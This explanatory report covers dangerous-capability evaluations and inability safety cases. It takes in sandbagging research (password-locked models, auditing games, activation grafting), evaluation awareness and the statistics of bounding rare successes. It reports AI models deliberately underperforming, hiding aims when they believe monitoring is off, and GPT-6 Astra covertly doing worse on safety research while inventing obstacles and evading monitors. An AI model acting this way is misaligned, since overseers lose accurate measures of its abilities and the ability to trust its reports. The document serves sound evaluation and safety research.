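The tests, from a second paper that Phuong and colleagues published in 2025, measured stealth (the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing) and situational awareness (what a model understands about itself and its surroundings). Models did poorly at the time. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not crossed either of the company's two instrumental reasoning thresholds.

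These results supported the argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two abilities it would need to cause severe harm covertly. Six people spent about four person-months examining that argument for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They found that the tests gave moderate support to narrow claims, such as that the model didn't reliably show top human-level stealth on these tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. They also noted that Google DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't sandbagging.

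The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after faulty software sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither accident involved deception. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample. A model with the right access might need to get only one bad change past its overseers, and discovering it an hour later would be too late to prevent the harm.

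The reviewers also worried that developers work to give models some of the abilities they must lack for this argument to hold. For example, a model that understands its own situation is a more useful assistant.

This inability claim did not last long. Google's 2026 framework includes a tier of thresholds below the Critical Capability Levels. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon had passed 14 of 15 stealth and situational-awareness challenges, and the company could not rule out that the model had reached the corresponding lower-tier threshold.

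A high score like this is much easier to interpret than a low one, because a model can't pass by sandbagging. It means that the developer can no longer use failure on these tests as evidence that the model is safe, though it doesn't show that Gemini 4 Argon is misaligned or that it could cause a catastrophe. The same report includes a broader assessment of loss-of-control risk and a separate assessment of the model's alignment.

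### Practising on models that underperform by design

Sandbagging is difficult to study in ordinary models because nobody knows what they are hiding, so researchers build models with a known hidden ability. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the password-locked models that METR suggests for checking elicitation. Researchers can measure such a model's true ability with the password, then see how much of it others can recover without the password.

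Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning reliably recovered the ability. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods of recovering hidden abilities from password-locked models and from models locked by circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity. Prompting and fine-tuning could recover these abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Activation steering, which pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it runs, did not work.

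Tice and colleagues tried noise injection, which makes small random changes to a model's weights. These changes normally make a model worse, but if the model is sandbagging, they might disrupt whatever makes it underperform and so raise its score. The method would be convenient because evaluators wouldn't need correct demonstrations to train the model on. However, it failed on all eleven password-locked models in a later comparison by Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*.

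### The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game

Recovering a known hidden ability is easier than finding out whether a model is hiding one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested both in a contest run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute. A red team trained five models based on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Two were sandbaggers, meaning they scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given a password. The other three did not sandbag but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

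| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Methods | Reading transcripts, prompting, and probes that look for deception in a model's internal activity | Training the models as well |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In phase one, the blue team missed a sandbagger and accused all three honest models. The probes correctly detected sandbagging in one model, but the honest models' odd habits also triggered them. In phase two, the blue team found the sandbagger it had missed. Still, it could have classified two of the five models correctly by calling them all sandbaggers.

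Yet when Taylor and colleagues trained both sandbaggers on a single correct answer to a question from the relevant test, the models showed their full ability. The same training was less useful for detecting sandbagging because it sometimes improved honest models too.

For an inability argument, recovering the ability matters more than identifying which models are sandbagging. The developer needs to know how well the model can do, not why it did badly. Wrongly concluding that a model is sandbagging does little harm if the developer responds by training the model and using the higher score.

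However, the demonstration had to come from the test the model was sandbagging. Training on other tests did not work, and neither did training the model not to refuse. Evaluators therefore need a correct demonstration for each kind of dangerous task. They can get one for a multiple-choice question about virology, but nobody can write a correct solution for a weapon that doesn't exist yet.

Long tasks are also a problem because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, a model's own output gradually takes it away from the examples it trained on. A capable model might notice the difference and start sandbagging again. Training on demonstrations from a model that is itself sandbagging could teach underperformance. Balesni and colleagues also consider gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training to avoid bringing out an ability, though they thought this might be far beyond the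 systems of 2024.

The contest can't show how often the training would work on other models. Training that failed on 30% of sandbaggers would still succeed on both of two sandbaggers 49% of the time. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags because of its own goals. But a model that sandbags for its own goals might have to reason about its strategy where someone could read it, which would make the model easier to catch.

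### Looking for the lock inside the model

In 2026, Le and colleagues tried to recover hidden abilities without training. They compared a model's internal activity when it was answering honestly with its activity when it was sandbagging, then set the relevant part of that activity to its honest value, a method they call reference-grafting. Earlier activation steering only pushed the activity in the right direction, often not far enough. Accuracy stayed low until the setting passed a threshold, then rose sharply.

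Grafting recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between sandbagging and honest performance in the eleven password-locked models. If a model scored 30% when sandbagging and 90% when honest, recovering 95% of the gap would bring it to 87%. The method needed only two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging examples. It also worked on the password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game*, although it recovered only 44% of the gap in one of them.

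The password might make the test too easy, so Le and colleagues also used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to create a model that answered wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. It scored 85% without such a hint and 4% with one. Grafting again recovered about 99% of the gap.

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) applied an idea from brain research to attention heads, the small components that pass information between the words in a text. They measured which heads tended to be active together while four open-weight models answered 400 general-knowledge questions, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer incorrectly. In all four models, and with all four ways of grouping the heads, heads that normally worked as a group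 became less connected when the model was sandbagging. Switching off the heads that lost the most connections recovered more of the hidden ability than switching off random ones, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

The change in connections was small, though. The smallest drop was 0.31 percentage points, and rewording the honest prompt could change the figure by up to 0.24 points.

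Both methods start with examples of the same model being honest and sandbagging. With a real model, evaluators may have neither. They can't assume that examples of another kind of sandbagging will work, because Le and colleagues found that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each left a different internal pattern. What they learned from a model's answers to school science questions helped them recover hidden knowledge about hazardous subjects, but only when the model was sandbagging for the same reason on both. Grafting also failed on models locked by circuit-breaking. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might have yet another pattern, so finding nothing in an ordinary model with these methods is weak evidence that it is hiding nothing.

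### Models that know they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model could sandbag without it by deliberately doing badly at a dangerous task wherever the task came up. But a model that can recognise tests can fail them deliberately and still use the dangerous capability elsewhere.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility that it was being tested. This was more common in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, such as those in which a model could resist shutdown.

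Evaluation awareness can make a model look more dangerous as well as safer. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found that it sometimes made Gemini models behave worse, because they concluded that they were being tested on their deceptive abilities and ought to pass. On an ability test, trying to pass would help the evaluators by bringing out the model's best performance. Evaluators therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

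In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) tried changing what a model believes about being watched. Telling a suspicious model that nobody is monitoring it may not work, since the model may think the claim is part of the test. So they first fine-tuned models on invented documents that made the claim believable. In one experiment, they instructed a model to care only about sales and to hide this from its developers. When told that monitoring was off, it hid the company's bad practices from a customer 11% of the time before the fine-tuning and 90% afterwards.

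Across their experiments, the fine-tuning widened the difference between monitored and unmonitored behaviour by 24 to 68 percentage points. Such fine-tuning could help evaluators persuade a sandbagging model that it is safe to succeed. But Haroen and colleagues warn that a model whose behaviour does not change may still be hiding something, because it may not have believed the documents.

The researchers built their test models because none of the 13 open-weight models they tried reliably concealed misaligned aims when it suspected oversight. This is mildly reassuring about those models, but it also means the evidence that the method works comes from models that researchers had told or trained to misbehave.

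### GPT-6 Astra's hidden underperformance

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was not built to underperform, was doing worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as capabilities research, which aims to make models more able. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version.

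When the work was about safety, Astra performed over a third below its demonstrated ability. If the danger threshold for these tasks had been 15%, evaluators who used only the safety version would have wrongly concluded that the model was below it. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, so a lack of alerts would not have been good evidence that the model was trying.

The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many such tasks, like teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. An open refusal is also much less of a problem for interpreting a score, because it is obvious that the model hasn't shown what it can do.

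A model could have similar doubts about dangerous capability tests, which ask it to help with attacks and weapons. OpenAI's study doesn't show that Astra held back on those tests, and Astra didn't hide every dangerous ability, since it broke through a browser's defences when OpenAI asked it to. But its low scores on biology tests now need more supporting evidence than they would have before the study.

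Evaluators can check for this kind of underperformance by describing the same task in several ways and using the highest score. Equal scores would be some evidence that the description doesn't matter, though a model could hold back equally under every description. Astra's 16% is likewise only a lower bound on what it could do.

The check needs repeating for each new model. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap between the two kinds of research. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so it can't easily predict whether the next model will have the same problem.

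### Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic claimed that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. This claim is more cautious than Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it allows for some chance that the models have such capabilities and doesn't rule out weaker ones.

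The claim is mainly about stealth, so it doesn't rule out harm that people would notice too late. The CrowdStrike outage was obvious within hours, but by then the computers had crashed. A developer relying on a lack of covert capabilities also has to show that its staff could stop or reverse any sabotage the model failed to hide.

Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) was an earlier attempt at this kind of assessment. It concerned sabotage, which the company expected to be the route to any loss of control. The report concentrated on Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had studied especially closely, and set out conditions under which the argument would also cover later models. Anthropic found that Opus 4.1 met them. Reusing an argument in this way saves a lot of work, but the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra shows that a new model can covertly underperform even if the previous one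 did not. The conditions for reuse should therefore include new checks for sandbagging, even if the new model's scores are about the same.

How much the claim can support depends on what probability "unlikely" stands for. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities, and a 5% chance that a model with them would use them to cause a catastrophe. The overall risk would be 0.5%, five times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable limit. To meet that limit without lowering the 5%, Anthropic would need to be 98% sure that the model lacked these capabilities. It would be hard to get that much confidence from tests the model failed if it might have recognised that it was being tested.

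## Working out what failed attempts show

Even when a model is performing as well as it can, a run of failures doesn't prove that it will never succeed. A model that succeeds on average once in every hundred attempts could easily fail 50 times in a row. A developer therefore has to work out the highest success rate that is still plausible given the failures, and then consider what an attacker could do with a model that succeeded that often.

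### The upper bound after no successes

Suppose a model has the same probability $p$ of succeeding on every attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

When $p$ is small, $3/n$ is a good approximation of the exact bound, because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$. After 50 failures, the exact bound is 5.8% and the approximation is 6%.

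This means that if the true rate were above 5.8%, the evaluators would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below 5.8% may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the evaluators had reason to believe beforehand.

A rate of 5.8% may sound low, but an attacker can keep trying. If the true rate is at the bound, an attacker with $m$ attempts succeeds at least once with probability

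$$1-(1-p)^m = 1 - 0.05^{m/n}$$

With 100 attempts, that is $1 - 0.05^2$, or 99.75%. So 50 straight failures are compatible with near-certain success for this attacker.

| Failures, with no success | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of success in 100 attempts, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | over 99.99% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.75% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
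| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1.0% |

To support a claim that an attacker has at most a 1% chance of succeeding, evaluators need about 300 failures, with no successes, for each attempt the attacker can make. If the attacker can make 100 attempts, they need about 30,000 failures. If each attempt used 50 million tokens, the limit in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, and tokens cost $8 per million, the evaluators would spend $12 million on this one task. The attacker would spend $40,000, and could afford more attempts as prices fell.

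A single success would refute a claim that the model can never do the task, but the evaluators could still bound the model's success rate. The bound would rise from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so they would need about 47,000 attempts instead of 30,000 to reach the same bound.

### Many attempts at one task, or one attempt at many

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates how often a model succeeds at one task from how many tasks of that kind it can solve, because differences between tasks and limits on the number of attempts both affect what a result can show.

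If a model solves none of ten tasks, the same formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of such tasks that it can solve. Repeating the same ten tasks hardly lowers this bound. If the model could solve 20% of all such tasks, the evaluators would still have an 11% chance of picking ten that it couldn't solve, and no number of repeats would reveal the mistake. If they made 50 attempts at each task, it would be wrong to count 500 failures and report a bound of 0.6%, because that would treat 50 attempts at one task as evidence about 50 different tasks.

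Even the 26% figure holds only if the evaluators drew the ten tasks at random from all the relevant ones. They usually choose tasks by hand, so the formula doesn't strictly apply.

Repeating a task is still useful for finding out whether a model can solve it, because one failed run shows little about what the next would do. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of AI agents on a software engineering benchmark. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and small differences grew into different strategies.

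A model that solves a task 1% of the time still has a 61% chance of failing all 50 attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) identifies this as the main obstacle to predicting success over many attempts, because sampling a task n times can't distinguish between success rates from 0 to 1/n. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) gets around this by fitting a smooth distribution to the success rates of all the tasks and using it to predict the results of many more attempts. But if the model never succeeded at any task, the prediction depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

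### Attempts unlike the ones tested

The upper bound on the success rate applies only to attempts like those the evaluators made, with the same prompts, tools and computing budget. GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to break through a browser's defences. If evaluators had stopped every attempt after ten hours, they might have recorded 30,000 failures and calculated an upper bound of 0.01%. That bound would have been correct for ten-hour attempts but would not have applied to longer ones.

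Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that even innocent rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The models were trained to refuse, so the probabilities partly reflect willingness, but evaluators should allow for the possibility that wording may affect ability too.

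Failures can also have a common cause. If a broken tool makes every attempt fail, 50 failures are no more informative than one. The same is true if the model is sandbagging. An attacker's attempts aren't independent either. A person can learn from each failure and try something else, so the chance of success may rise with each attempt.

### Estimating success that is too rare to see

Tens of thousands of full attempts are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate a low success rate from fewer. In their 2024 tests of Gemini models, Phuong and colleagues split long tasks into milestones. They started the model from a prepared state at each milestone, measured how often it reached the next one, and multiplied the rates. If a task has two stages and the model passes each 10% of the time, it completes the task 1% of the time. A hundred full runs would have a 37% chance of producing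 no successes, while a hundred runs of each stage would produce about ten successes per stage.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested this method on ten tasks that the models could sometimes complete, so that they could compare its estimates with real success rates. Nine of the ten real rates fell within the method's 97.5% intervals when they counted only runs that passed every milestone in the expected order. But when they counted any run with the right final answer, seven fell outside, and the method consistently underestimated the success rate. Some runs had reached the answer by a route the milestones didn't cover. The researchers had chosen highly sequential tasks, which favour the method, so it would probably do worse on open-ended ones.

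Phuong and colleagues also used expert help when a model couldn't pass a milestone. The model suggests several possible next steps, ranked by how likely it was to produce them, and an expert picks the first that would make progress. If the expert picks the suggestion in position $i$, the estimated chance of success is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{i(i+1)}$$

Each step multiplies the estimate by 1/2 if the model's first suggestion is used, 1/6 if the second is, and 1/12 if the third is. Even a perfect first suggestion halves the estimate, so a model that was certain to complete ten easy steps would get an estimate of 1 in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were far too low on all their tasks and correlated little with the real success rates.

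Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error for an inability argument, because they make a capable model look safe.

#### What a failed attempt costs the attacker

Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at each of the four milestones in one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks. The reported upper bound on the probability of completing the task in one go was below 1 in 2,700. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked what the same 40 failures show about a long series of attempts, each a single try at one milestone.

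The answer depends on whether the model loses its progress when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and the record supports 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% over at least 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the record supports the same conclusion for only ten attempts.

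A success rate of 8.8% at each milestone, which is consistent with the 40 failures, illustrates the gap. At that rate, a model that kept its progress would average nearly nine successes in 100 attempts and need only four, so it would complete the task about 98% of the time. Someone writing malware on their own computer can save their work after each step, while someone who sets off an alarm inside a company's network may have to start again. Developers should work out which situation their threat model resembles before they rely on a milestone estimate.

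Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also show how a hidden common cause can make the calculation wrong. Suppose a model passes each of two milestones 10% of the time. If the results are independent, it passes both 1% of the time. If both depend on whether it happens to choose the right approach at the start, it could pass both 10% of the time.

#### Extrapolating from the most extreme results

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how a model would respond to the worst of many thousands of prompts by testing a few hundred. They measured the probability $p$ that each prompt would produce a given harmful output and converted it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. For many distributions, the share of prompts $S$ that score above $\psi$ eventually follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

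$$\log S = a\psi + b$$

They fitted the line to the ten highest scores. To predict the score of the worst prompt in 100,000, they set $S$ to 1/100,000 and solved for $\psi$.

In tests on dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. The method usually erred on the safe side, but it underestimated the risk 34% of the time, which is a lot for a safety decision. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time.

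Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and they did not test what happens when people adapt their prompts to the model or use different kinds of prompts. Their method also needs some probabilities above zero. They could often calculate the probability of a particular sentence directly, even if the model had never produced it. Nobody can do that for a successful cyberattack, which could take countless forms, so if every attempt failed, there would be no data to extrapolate from.

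#### Making rare events common

Later work mostly uses importance sampling, in which researchers alter a model to make the rare event more common, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular output, researchers weight that output a thousandth as much in the estimate.

Angell and colleagues used activation steering to make harmful answers more likely, which let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. They also found that a single attempt can miss a lot. One version of Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they made each request once, and to 74% at least once when they made each request 10,000 times.

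In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) changed the model's weights instead and estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. For one group of events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. But they tested it on only two small models, and on the smaller one, the 95th-percentile error of repeated estimates for these events averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude.

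Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, developed an approach that Højmark and colleagues had suggested. The method pauses a model partway through its answers, copies the unfinished answers that look most likely to lead to the rare event, and drops some of the others. Each copy carries a smaller weight, so the final estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average.

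Unbiased estimates can still be misleading. If an event happens once in a million attempts, ordinary sampling with 1,000 attempts gives an unbiased estimate of its rate, but that estimate will be zero 99.9% of the time and almost always a thousand times the true rate otherwise. Importance sampling is also unbiased, but most of its estimates would be too low if the altered model rarely took a route to the event that the original sometimes takes.

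These three methods are promising for rare outputs in response to a fixed prompt. An attack that takes a model many hours is harder to study with them, because researchers would need a way to recognise partial progress. Pushing a model towards harmful answers may also overcome its reluctance without making it better at the task.

### What software testers learned about very low failure rates

Engineers who test safety-critical software have the same problem, except that the rare event they look for is a software failure rather than a model's success. Civil aircraft, for example, may have to meet a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this limit is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have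 about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

If software has run without failure for some period, and the tester has no other reason to trust it, there is an even chance that it will fail within another period of the same length. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the tester would need to have already seen a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion for software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that testing can hardly ever demonstrate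 such reliability.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception when testers can run the software much faster than people will use it. If a system receives one input a month and testers can process ten a second, the testing time falls to 16 days. AI evaluators have some of this advantage because they can run many copies of a model at once. At 29 hours each, 30,000 attempts would take one copy 99 years, but 1,000 copies could finish in 36 days.

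So evaluators with enough money could show that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 1% chance of succeeding at a task. But they could not show that the risk is below one in ten million per year, the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case. Even if only one person made one attempt each year, and any success caused a catastrophe, they would need about 30 million clean failures, which would take the 1,000 copies another 99 years. A developer who claims a risk this low has to rely on something besides the failed attempts.

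### How prior beliefs change the result

In a Bayesian calculation, evaluators begin with a prior, a set of probabilities for what the model might be able to do, and update it using the test results. Littlewood and Strigini model a tester who starts in complete ignorance. If we apply their formula to attempts instead of hours, the chance that an attacker fails all of $m$ attempts, after evaluators have seen $n$ failures, is

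$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

If evaluators have failed 50 times, an attacker with 100 attempts has a two in three chance of succeeding at least once. That is lower than 99.75% because the formula averages over all the possible success rates, while the upper bound assumes nearly the worst rate. The evaluators would need 9,900 failures instead of 30,000 to bring the attacker's chance down to 1%.

A more confident prior makes a much bigger difference. Suppose the evaluators are already 90% sure that the model can't do the task at all:

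| Belief before testing | Attacker's chance in 100 attempts, after 50 failures |
|---|---|
| Complete ignorance | 67% |
| 90% sure that it can't; otherwise, a success rate of 1% | 4.0% |
| 90% sure that it can't; otherwise, all success rates equally likely | 0.14% |

The last two rows both start with 90% confidence that the model lacks the capability, but one result is nearly 30 times the other. If a capable model could have any success rate, it would probably have succeeded at least once in 50 attempts, but one with a 1% success rate would probably have failed them all. In that second case, the failures lower the chance that the model is capable only from 10% to 6.3%. Developers who rely on a prior should therefore state both how likely they think the model is to be capable and how often they would expect a capable model to succeed.

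A strong prior can also make the tests almost irrelevant. If the evaluators' prior is equivalent to 950 earlier failures, it puts 95% of the probability on success rates below about 0.31%. Another 50 failures lower that limit only to 0.30%. Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example, in which a tester who wants to claim a million hours of reliability after 1,000 hours of testing essentially has to believe that claim before testing begins.

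#### Evidence that can justify a prior

A good track record is one source of confidence. If a developer's last eight models all lacked an ability, and we knew nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini would give the next model a 9/10 chance of lacking it too. But this assumes that the new model is like the old ones, and developers build each new model to be more capable. Past inability is therefore weakest as evidence about the abilities that are improving fastest. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures to attack hardened software were no guide to how GPT-6 Astra would do at the same task.

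How the model failed is more useful evidence than the upper bound on its success rate. A model that never got past the first stage of a task is probably further from success than one that failed at the last stage, although the upper bound is the same for both. Failure at much easier tasks, as with GPT-2, is even stronger evidence that a model lacks the capability.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for how much repeated failures should change evaluators' minds. If a capable model would fail $n$ tests with probability $(1-q_1)^n$, and an incapable one with probability $(1-q_0)^n$, then $n$ failures multiply the odds that the model is capable by

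$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

Kaur compares a dangerous model that produces harm on 0.1% of prompts with an acceptable one that does so on 0.05%. If a model produces no harm on 520 prompts, the odds that it is dangerous are multiplied by 0.77, which is barely any evidence of safety. But if a dangerous model would pass a capability test 90% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time, a single failure divides the odds of danger by nine.

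Evaluators might start with a 10% chance that a model is capable of a hard task. If they use easier tests that capable models pass 90% of the time and incapable models pass 10% of the time, two independent failures lower that chance to 0.14%. Fifty failures at a task that a capable model completes 1% of the time lower it only to 6.3%. Evaluators can therefore learn far more from a few easier tests than from many repeats of a very hard one, provided they have good grounds for the 90% figure. They could check it by giving the easier tests to other models that can already do the hard task, or to password-locked models.

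## Allowing for what users can add after release

A bound calculated from failed attempts covers only attempts like the ones the evaluators made. After release, users can write better prompts, connect the model to new tools, build a better scaffold, pay for more computing per answer, or fine-tune the model. A great many people can afford to make these improvements because they don't require repeating pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Few organisations can afford to train a model like GPT-4, which took roughly $50 million of computing according to an estimate cited in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023).

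### How much users could add in 2023

Davidson and colleagues reviewed improvements of five kinds: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. To compare them, they estimated how much extra training would have raised a model's score by the same amount. They call this the compute-equivalent gain:

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

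Here $C$ is the compute used to train the model, and $C'$ is the compute needed to train a model that does equally well without the improvement.

In one example, a model generated 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a checker (a copy of the model trained to judge solutions) selected the best one. A small model with a checker outperformed a model without one that was trained with 26 times as much computing, so adding the checker helped more than a 26-fold increase in training computing.

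| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a web browser | over 13 | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| A scaffold that explores many possible solutions | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| A checker that picks from 100 solutions | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |
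| Training on coding puzzles the model wrote itself | over 22 | about 0.04% | unchanged |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reviews techniques for improving a model after its initial training. Most of them raised performance more than using five times the training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For a model that cost $50 million to train, 1% is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000.

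These estimates were rough even in 2023. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and researchers tend to report the benchmarks on which their technique does best. When extra training barely helps with a task, even a modest improvement counts as an enormous gain. One combination of techniques had an implausible estimated gain of 1.2 million on a maths benchmark. The gains also can't simply be multiplied together, since two techniques may fix the same weakness.

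Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so users can't get the same gains by adding them after release. But a test result is still best treated as a lower bound on what the model may be able to do later, as Davidson and colleagues advise.

### What eight hours of computing added in 2025

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured what an attacker could add to an open-weight coding model on a very small budget. They allowed the equivalent of eight hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, which would cost $24 at a rental price of $3 an hour.

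The attacker could improve the agent in five ways:

- let it try each task more often
- give it more steps per try
- have it rewrite its own prompt after a failure
- train it on its own successful solutions
- have it redesign its own scaffold

The agent's score on a set of hacking challenges rose by more than 40% relative to where it started, even though the attacker had no stronger model to learn from and no outside expert. A 40% relative increase would take a score from 50% to 70%, for example.

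Wei and colleagues also checked which of these five ways earlier evaluations had tested. OpenAI's report on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude 3.7 Sonnet included repeated attempts but none of the other four.

Hacking suits this kind of improvement because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked, and success can pay well. Some targets limit failed attempts, for instance by locking an account after several wrong passwords. But an attacker can study such a target, build a copy, and practise on it before making one real attempt. So a developer can't assume that an attacker with only one try has had no practice.

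The 40% figure comes from only 36 challenges, all written for high school students, and it might be higher or lower for a newer model. Newer models may gain less from simple fixes, but McFadyen and colleagues found that these models tended to gain more from large computing budgets.

### Cheaper attempts

An attacker can also gain simply because prices fall. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

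Suppose an attacker has $1,000, each attempt costs $100, and the model succeeds once in 200 attempts on average. If nothing changes except the price, the attacker's chances grow like this:

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts, if prices fall 5-fold a year | 10 | 50 | 250 |
| Chance of at least one success | 4.9% | 22% | 71% |
| Attempts, if prices fall 13-fold a year | 10 | 130 | 1,690 |
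| Chance of at least one success | 4.9% | 48% | 99.98% |

The slower rate is included because estimates differ. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold for one maths test and 3.23-fold for another. The benchmarks behind the 13-fold figure cover maths, science and games of skill, according to Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), and none of them measures a dangerous task.

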